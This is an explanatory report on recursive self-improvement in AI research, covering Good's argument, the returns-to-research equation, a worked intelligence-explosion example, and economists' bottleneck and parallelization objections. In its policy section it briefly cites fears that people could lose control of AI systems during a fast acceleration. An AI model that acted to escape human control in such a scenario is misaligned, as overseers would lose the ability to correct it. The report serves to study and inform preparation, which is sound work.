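# AI systems that improve AI systems: the economic and social consequences, and the case for preparing early

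## What it means for AI systems to improve AI systems

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of making better AI systems: having ideas, writing code, running experiments, gathering data, training and testing. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now give a growing share of this work to AI systems, which already write most of these companies' code. When AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. The term applies even if people are still involved and progress is not speeding up.

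A modern AI system, or model, is a very large set of numbers that a developer tunes by training. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data and adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The program's design involves many choices, any of which might be wrong. Suppose a company asks its current model to improve one of them. The model proposes a change, perhaps a new schedule for how large the adjustments should be as training goes on. It writes the code, trains one small test model with the old schedule and one with the new, and compares the results. If the new schedule works better, and still does in larger tests, the company uses it to train its next model. That model is a little more capable, or equally capable but takes less computing power to train, and it takes over the search for the next change.

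Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a small version of this cycle at every release. In the exercise, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. Recent versions of Claude speed up the code far more than a skilled researcher does in four to eight hours. But people set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and the small model is not Claude's successor. The exercise therefore covers only the middle of the cycle, leaving out the choice of what is worth trying and the scaling up to a full-sized system.

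Earlier AI systems already contributed to parts of this cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in such networks. Each project made one improvement to one component, whereas today's systems can carry out several steps of the research in a row.

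### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea that such a cycle might run away dates from 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, this machine could design even better machines. He concluded that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.

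Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument in the 2000s. He popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at several universities and at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In a December 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a capable process applied to itself would probably either flatline or go "FOOM", meaning improve explosively fast. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely improbable. As of 2026, using AI to improve AI has led to neither outcome, but people still do much of the work, so this is hardly a fair test of his forecast.

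Good's premises do not guarantee the intelligence explosion that he said would "unquestionably" follow. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine improves on itself by ten points on some scale when it designs its successor, and each later machine adds half the previous gain. The process never stops, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink this way as the machines improve. As Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the philosopher David Chalmers called this missing premise the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

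There are good reasons to doubt that AI systems can keep improving AI systems without increasing effort. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and the remaining ones take more work. Economists call this diminishing returns, and they have measured it in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. Adding researchers also leads to more duplicated work.

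Unlike an improved crop, an improved AI system can do research on AI. Ideas get harder to find, but the research effort available to find them also grows, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. Economists express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, and Good's argument does not establish which is the case.

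### Four terms that are easy to confuse

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's output today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow |
| Full automation of AI R&D | AI systems can do all AI research work at least as well and as cheaply as human researchers |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power |
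| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less |

Feedback loops are common in technology. Faster chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design faster chips, and the industry has had this loop for decades. Full automation of research is a much stronger condition than a feedback loop, but it describes what AI systems can do, not what companies do with them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in research long after machines could replace them.

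Full automation might make AI research several times faster only once, with the gain then wearing away as research gets harder. I. J. Good and some later writers instead treated full automation as enough to set off an explosion. Research could also accelerate before it is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a threshold for acceleration that depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity, and a strong enough loop could cross it while people still do part of the work. They roughly estimate that the present loop is below the threshold and getting stronger.

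The phrase "without growth in outside inputs" matters because AI progress could speed up from growth in those inputs alone. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year in recent years, and staff at the leading companies two- to threefold. To show that the loop sustains itself, a researcher has to separate its contribution from that of added chips and staff.

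Two papers from September 2026 define the last term in the table differently. The table follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as certain growth curves do. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects capabilities to become infinite. He reads such a curve as describing a stretch of very fast growth that some limit will cut short, and he shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

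If AI made five years' progress in five months and then hit a ceiling, that would be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under the other. Governments would have to deal with those five months either way, so the broader definition is more useful, and this report uses it from here on. Chan and colleagues note that an explosion driven by software alone requires self-sustaining acceleration. Such acceleration isn't enough to guarantee an explosion, though, because progress can keep speeding up slowly.

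The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies even more. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened. Ord applies it whether AI does a small part of the work or all of it, and includes cases where the gains die out. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) raises the question of whether even "self" is accurate. The word is doubtful because, in the cycle described above, the model works on code and experiments, but a company decides to train the successor and pays for the chips.

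### Software, chips and money

Better AI can help developers build even better AI faster in three ways. It can improve software, which here means algorithms, data, code and research methods. It can help design and manufacture better chips. It can also earn revenue, which the developer spends on more chips.

All three channels are large. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates their growth. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5. Each year, algorithms have also needed only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same result. Together, these gains multiply effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. People and capital drove nearly all of this growth, so the figures show the size of each channel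 but are little evidence of how strongly AI now feeds back through it.

The software loop is the fastest of the three, because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once. A better chip design has to be manufactured and installed in data centres, and new factories take years to build. Companies also have to earn revenue from customers before they can spend it on chips, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Within individual AI companies, however, they think the loop from earnings to chips is clearly under way.

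The time each round of improvement takes matters as much as the gain it produces. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he cautions that he is not arguing by analogy. Each generation of neutrons in the pile was 1.0006 times the size of the one before. Because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged with a delay, the count doubled only every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team could watch the reaction climb and shut it down after 28 minutes. Without the delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same growth factor.

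In AI, the delay is the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. He argues that a burst of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time. For software, that time is short but far from zero. The largest training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

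This is why much of the debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It could arrive with the least warning, but it would get no new computing power from the two slower routes.

### Where the cycle can stick

A bottleneck is an input or task that limits the whole process no matter how much the others improve. If a project takes nine days of writing code and one day of testing, an AI system that writes code instantly cuts the total from ten days to one, but further improvements in coding can't shorten it any more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude began producing much more code and human review became the constraint. The company now has Claude also review each proposed change, which relieves that constraint until another step becomes the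 limit.

Several things could limit progress in the way the one-day test does. Most new ideas need testing, which uses experimental compute, the computing power spent on testing research ideas rather than on training or running a finished model. Useful data may run short, and some steps simply take time. Some tasks may also resist automation. The usual candidate is research taste, the judgement about which problems and results deserve attention.

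There can also be a limit to how much a single component can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel works at 50 percent efficiency, no AI, however intelligent, can make it more than twice as good. AI may also be much better at improving some components than others. Progress would then probably be fast at first, while the easy component improves, and slow down once the neglected components limit the whole system.

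Bottlenecks and diminishing returns call for different remedies. When returns diminish, extra research effort still produces progress, but each advance takes more effort than the last. A fast-growing workforce of AI systems might be able to supply that effort. At a true bottleneck, extra effort achieves almost nothing until somebody increases the supply of the scarce input or finds a way to manage with less of it. Companies have strong reasons to look for such ways. For example, some results from small experiments already predict what will happen at larger scale, and better predictions would reduce the compute needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues treat it as unsettled how far such savings can go.

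### The two disputes

One dispute is over how much AI could speed up AI research. Chan and colleagues read the preliminary evidence as showing that software alone could compress years of progress into months. Genewein and colleagues observe that runaway growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve long before it approaches infinity, and that nobody knows when this would happen for automated AI research. New measurements have not resolved the dispute. In November 2026 METR published a study that found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports sceptics' objections that Anthropic had withheld much of the data from the public version and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic had commissioned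 the study and was days away from selling shares to the public. These objections do not refute the finding, but outsiders cannot check it properly.

Fast progress inside a laboratory might also have modest effects outside it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI systems could become superb at optimising code, where results can be tested quickly and clearly, and improve much less at work where success is hard to judge. Even broad capabilities change little until firms, governments and people adopt them, a process economists call diffusion. Anthropic, which expects a great deal from the technology, concedes that even with more intelligence, it would take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

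The other dispute is whether to act before there is proof that the acceleration is coming. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking, so governments need to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. *Iron Makes Iron* warns that fear of the loop is already producing bad policy. Such policy, it says, treats the long-standing use of AI to improve AI as if something were wrong with it, and ignores the resulting harm to economic growth and national security. Yet the paper supports laws that would keep people in practical control of AI development, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one.

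People's views on how likely an intelligence explosion is do not determine which policies they support. For example, someone who thinks an explosion unlikely may still want companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and someone who expects one may still oppose limits on the pace of AI development.

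## The case that progress could be compressed into months and must be prepared for now

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems think governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion before anyone knows whether it will happen. They argue that fully automating AI R&D could set one off, and that building safeguards might take longer than the explosion itself. Chan and colleagues make this case most fully. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Two others, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already made the software-driven version of the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson works at Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of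 advanced AI.

The authors claim that an intelligence explosion is possible, a weaker claim than some of the coverage suggests. Olson writes at one point that self-improving models "will" create one, though he also reports that the authors consider it far from certain. A serious chance is enough for their argument because they think the stakes are high.

Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to take over AI R&D before most other work. The work is almost entirely digital, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs faster. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's and hold the data on them. A company that automated its research would gain a large advantage over its rivals. The rest of the world might therefore look normal when the acceleration began. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things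 very crazy, very fast*, AI is still far from being able to do most jobs and daily life goes on as before, while ten million digital researchers in a data centre work on better algorithms.

### Millions of automated researchers

Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today. A company that wants more of them has to hire and train them, but it can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues therefore expect full automation to add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

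They get this figure by dividing the amount of text that a company's chips can produce in a day by the amount that an AI system produces when it does a researcher's day of work. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day with the computing power it has for running its models. For the AI system's output, they use a benchmark of AI R&D tasks, where models generated about 5 × 10⁵ (half a million) tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day.

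10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million. The authors think the number of tokens per researcher-day could be about ten times higher or lower, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. They might need far more, since a more capable system may be larger or work longer on each problem. If each day of expert work took a hundred times as much computing power as the central estimate assumes, the same chips would support 200,000 AI researchers. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for paying customers. But 200,000 is many times the present number of human researchers, so this part of the argument can hold despite fairly large errors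 in the estimate.

It is harder to say how much those researchers would achieve. 80,000 Hours compares an early automated workforce of competent engineers to giving every human researcher a hundred assistants. Chan and colleagues reason that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so a much larger or faster workforce might speed it up substantially. This is suggestive, but the two cases aren't symmetrical, because if nine in ten researchers left, the rest would each have ten times as many chips for experiments, whereas a workforce ten times larger would have to share the same chips.

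The automated workforce would also keep growing without new chips. Whenever better software halves the computing power needed to run a system of a given ability, the company can run twice as many copies. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, but Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial share to software. They conclude that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

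### The feedback loop as an equation

A growing workforce speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the research gets harder. 80,000 Hours puts this as a plain question: if the effort going into AI algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same, do the algorithms at least double in quality? Chan and colleagues answer it with an equation that economists often use to describe innovation:

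dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding labour raises that speed. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

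Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement in proportion to the quality already reached:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

More research labour (E) raises the growth rate, and past progress (A) lowers it because the easy ideas are gone. While people do the research, E depends mostly on hiring. Under full automation, E depends on A, and the paper considers two ways this could work.

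In one, all software progress reduces the computing power needed to run AI systems. If A doubles, each copy needs half as much, so the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

In the other case, all software progress reduces the compute needed to train a system of a given ability. The company then uses the same chips to train a more capable system, so it gets better researchers instead of more of them. The paper again assumes that a doubling of A is worth twice as many researchers, which it admits is questionable.

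Either way, E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1.

### From a 4.5-month doubling to a year's progress in five weeks

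In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of estimates from three subfields of AI research. These values make r about 1.4. If the software doubles in quality, the workforce doubles with it, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. The software therefore improves 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last one.

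The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The table shows nine doublings, and its last two columns compare the software and its growth rate with those at the start.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Software quality | Growth rate at the end |
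|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

The growth rate passes ten times its starting level between the eighth and ninth doublings, about 17 months after full automation. At that point, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

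The five-week figure applies only to the pace at the end. Over the whole period, about 40 months of software progress at the starting pace, or nine doublings, takes about 17 months. Most of the acceleration comes late. The pace roughly triples in the first year, which observers might attribute to a good run of discoveries, then nearly quadruples in the next five months.

These dates depend heavily on the inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year. If it exactly tripled, the first doubling would take about seven and a half months and all nine about 29 months. A lower r would make a much bigger difference. If r were 1.1, with β and the length of the first doubling unchanged, a tenfold speed-up would take about five years by the same formula. By then the software would have to be about eight billion times better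 than at the start, compared with a few hundred times in the original example. Progress might well run into a limit before that. An r barely above 1 could therefore mean an acceleration that few people would call an explosion.

### What the equation leaves out

For simplicity, the example includes no limits on computing power or data. Its 20 million automated researchers never wait for chips to test their ideas, and no training run takes long enough to hold up everyone's work.

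The values of λ and β also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, while the equation describes progress on a fixed stock. Some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train with a lot of computing power but much smaller ones when they train with little. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r lower on a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest. The extra chips may also help explain why λ is as high as 1.40. Taken literally, that value means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work.

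The quantity A has to cover both cheaper systems and more capable ones, and the authors say nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. The size of the workforce depends most directly on how cheaply systems run, but existing estimates of r measure how cheaply companies can train them. The equation could also underestimate progress. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, and a more capable system would then be worth more than the equation allows. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.

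Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, and much faster growth might follow different rules. This equation also fails if extended far enough. If every doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months, so the software would become infinitely good less than two months after the ninth doubling. That can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and chips can run only so fast. The authors agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but they do not know how much progress would come first. Their example is best read as an illustration of what would happen if r stayed at 1.4, and it is of little use for predicting dates.

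They also address bottlenecks that the equation ignores, including data. They concede that after 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. But AI systems have recently improved at mathematics and coding by learning from their own attempts, which a computer can check. This method suits AI research well, since a system can change some code, run it and see whether the result is better. It may work much less well in a field like biology, where experiments are slow and costly.

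On tasks that resist automation, they cite a 2026 theoretical study by Davidson and three other economists. It found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This only indirectly supports an explosion driven by software alone. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

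### How many years could fit into one

The size of an intelligence explosion depends on how far software can improve before the acceleration stops. Chan and colleagues leave this open, but Davidson and Houlden try to estimate it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for the unknown quantities. 80,000 Hours reports that Davidson considers three years of AI progress in one year the most likely outcome, and as many as ten years in one possible.

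Compressing three years of AI progress into one would be a very large change. If the number of systems that a set of chips can run normally triples every year, three years of progress would multiply it by 27. A company that started with 10 million digital workers could run about 270 million a year later, and each would be more capable. 80,000 Hours compares such a jump with the step from the original GPT-4, which was poor at mathematics and coding, to GPT-5, which performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad less than three years later.

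The least certain number in the simulation is the limit to how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden interviewed various people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the results. In a comment on the paper, one of its authors called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed with a critic that the real uncertainty was far wider than the simulation allowed. The author also agreed that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. By the same reasoning, if the limit could also be much lower than they assumed, a small, short-lived acceleration would become more likely too.

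Even the more dramatic forecasts are now slower than early writers imagined. Yudkowsky's "FOOM" was a take-off that could happen overnight. Few people now find this plausible, according to 80,000 Hours, because experiments and training runs take time. People who expect a fast take-off now typically expect it to last 3 to 12 months. Another camp, which includes more economists, expects little from algorithms alone and thinks chips and robots will drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. 80,000 Hours also reports that experts in the technology give a 40 to 60 percent chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. They give only about a 10 percent chance that AI will become vastly more capable than humans within two years of reaching human level, a figure the article's author thinks is too low.

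### Why its proponents want to start now

Chan and colleagues argue that safeguards will come too late if governments start on them only after extremely capable systems exist. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and the acceleration might take months.

In the worked example, a government that waits until AI research is clearly moving three times as fast as before has about five months until the pace passes ten times the starting level. Few legislatures could draft and pass a law in that time, let alone hire people to enforce it. On the same numbers, even a government that acted on the day of full automation would have less than a year and a half.

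Governments might not even notice the acceleration in time. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of their research could become automated without outsiders knowing. The paper therefore recommends that governments find out what is happening inside the companies before doing much else. That includes learning how each company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Such data would also help researchers estimate r and help governments judge how much more preparation is necessary.

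Governments can prepare a measure without using it straight away. They could write an emergency plan that they never have to use, or pay for tools to check compliance with an international agreement that doesn't exist yet. This makes the proposal easier to defend than an immediate slowdown, which would need much stronger evidence that an explosion is coming.

The authors also see large potential benefits in an intelligence explosion, such as medical cures arriving years or decades sooner, and they say policymakers should weigh the harms of delaying progress, among other things. They still call for urgency because they fear that AI capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, that people could lose control of AI systems, and that whoever led in AI development could escape the usual checks on power.

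Much of this urgency depends on speed. If the acceleration took ten or twenty years, governments could adjust their laws as it happened. Chan and colleagues also concede that society might get more time than they fear. AI systems could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or hacking, long before they were superhuman in general, and these narrower systems could speed up safety research and help governments respond.

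## The case that bottlenecks will keep the acceleration limited

Many economists who study growth accept that AI can speed up research but doubt that millions of AI workers would produce results in proportion to their number. Research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest ones, which economists call weak links, set the pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists disagree about growth largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint.

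Charles Jones illustrates the point with computers in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix, a standard step in statistics, almost instantly. But as Jones notes in the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

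Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they emphasised that bottlenecks may limit how much automation increases growth, but also noted that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Much of the current debate is about how close AI research has to come to full automation before these limits stop mattering.

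### The arithmetic of a slow step

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. Suppose the steps of a research project have to happen one after another. AI takes over a share *a* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it *s* times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If an AI system that works 100 times as fast as people takes over half of a 100-day project, its 50 days of work shrink to half a day, but people still need 50 days for the rest. The project takes 50.5 days, so it runs about twice as fast. If the AI system takes over 90 percent of the work, the project takes 10.9 days and runs about nine times as fast. Making the system infinitely fast would then save less than one more day, because people would still need ten days for their share, so the project could run at most ten times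 as fast.

| Share of work done by AI | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

Doing more of the work can matter more than doing it faster. An AI system that does 99 percent of the work ten times as fast speeds up the whole job as much as one that does 90 percent a hundred times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same calculation to science in general and finds that speeding up 40 percent of the work 90-fold makes the whole only about 65 percent faster. He calls the analysis simplistic, partly because it treats the bottlenecks as fixed.

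### When tasks can replace one another

The formula also assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, but researchers can often make such trades. For example, a team without time to work out which experiment is best might run twenty small ones instead.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of the other. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one input helps, but every input remains essential. The weak-link argument assumes that research tasks fall in this range.

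Jones and Tonetti work out how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *a* of total costs, the most that output can rise is:

ceiling = (1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is tenfold if machines take over 90 percent, the same as in the project above. With the same 90 percent, the ceiling is only 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the US economy, and a thousandfold when σ is 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling disappears. People who agree about what AI can do may therefore expect very different results if they disagree about σ.

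Some evidence on σ in research comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which Benjamin Jones co-wrote and draws on in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Tasks were complements in every field, and the estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. However, the study compared teams with different members, so it is only indirect evidence about replacing people with machines. Jones also points out that a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

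Even with a σ of 0.5, research could accelerate enormously, because a laboratory would move its people and money to the tasks machines couldn't do. In one of Benjamin Jones's examples, machines start with half of all research tasks and a third of research spending. If they became infinitely good at those tasks and took over no others, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would go 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, 225 times. In the last case, the tasks left to people originally received a fifteenth of the budget. Research would go 15 times as fast because the other tasks no longer held it back, and 15 times as fast again because the whole budget would go to the remaining tasks.

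These initial speed-ups would shrink if discoveries then became harder to make. They also depend on a laboratory being able to speed up the remaining tasks by adding money and people, which is not possible for every task.

### What the slow link might be

Research taste could be one bottleneck, since people will have to keep choosing what to test if AI systems can't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may also help less with a model's basic architecture than with making a finished model run faster, because testing a new architecture costs much more.

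Experiments are another bottleneck, because a larger workforce would have to share the same chips. More careful thought might make up for running fewer experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues say that attempts to measure how far this is possible have been inconclusive.

Some delays come from the work itself. A long training run has to finish before anyone can learn from the final result, and research that depends on the physical world has to wait for factories, laboratories or patients. Benjamin Jones therefore expects AI's effect to differ greatly between fields. A superintelligent system might speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, which are almost entirely thinking, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics. AI research falls between these extremes because its products are software but its experiments need a lot of expensive equipment.

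Any of these bottlenecks could slow the process, but nobody has shown that any of them will. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say in a research note for METR that the evidence for the individual bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How many researchers can work at once

In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same factor however large the workforce already is. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this cannot be right. He observes that a manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can produce at least twice as much by doing everything twice, but making the same discovery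 a second time is almost worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once.

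Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI systems on one project, are an example. In his model, the amount of effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. Automation could reverse this by making researchers abundant very quickly.

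AI researchers can't avoid the problem by trying everything at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be so many possible versions of the model that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them. Some calculations within an experiment also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but finishing each one sooner requires faster chips or some other technical advance.

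The researchers also have to coordinate. AI systems have large advantages in this, since new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results. Trammell expects that moving from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But for now, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought very differently, may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He thinks AI teams should eventually become more varied than human ones, with enough investment.

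What happens next depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of the research workforce, the standard prediction of an explosion is unchanged.
- If it falls behind the workforce but still improves faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

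Trammell thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion, but he objects to inferring this, and especially its timing, from r alone. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out a software-only explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He suggests measuring the missing quantity by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Hardly anyone has studied this, so his argument makes forecasts less certain without showing how much slower progress would be.

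### A limit that moves

In reply to the weak-link argument, people who take an explosion seriously say that the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. In the 100-day project, the ten days of work left to people capped the speed-up at tenfold. If AI later learns to do nine of those days' work, the cap rises to a hundredfold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts this reply into a formula. Karthik Tadepalli works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. If there are L human researchers and AI can do a share *a* of the research tasks, the most research they can produce with unlimited AI labour is:

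maximum research = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

This ceiling is higher than Jones and Tonetti's because people move to the tasks that AI can't do. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. It is 4 times the output of the human researchers alone when AI can do half the tasks, 100 times at 90 percent, and 10,000 times at 99 percent.

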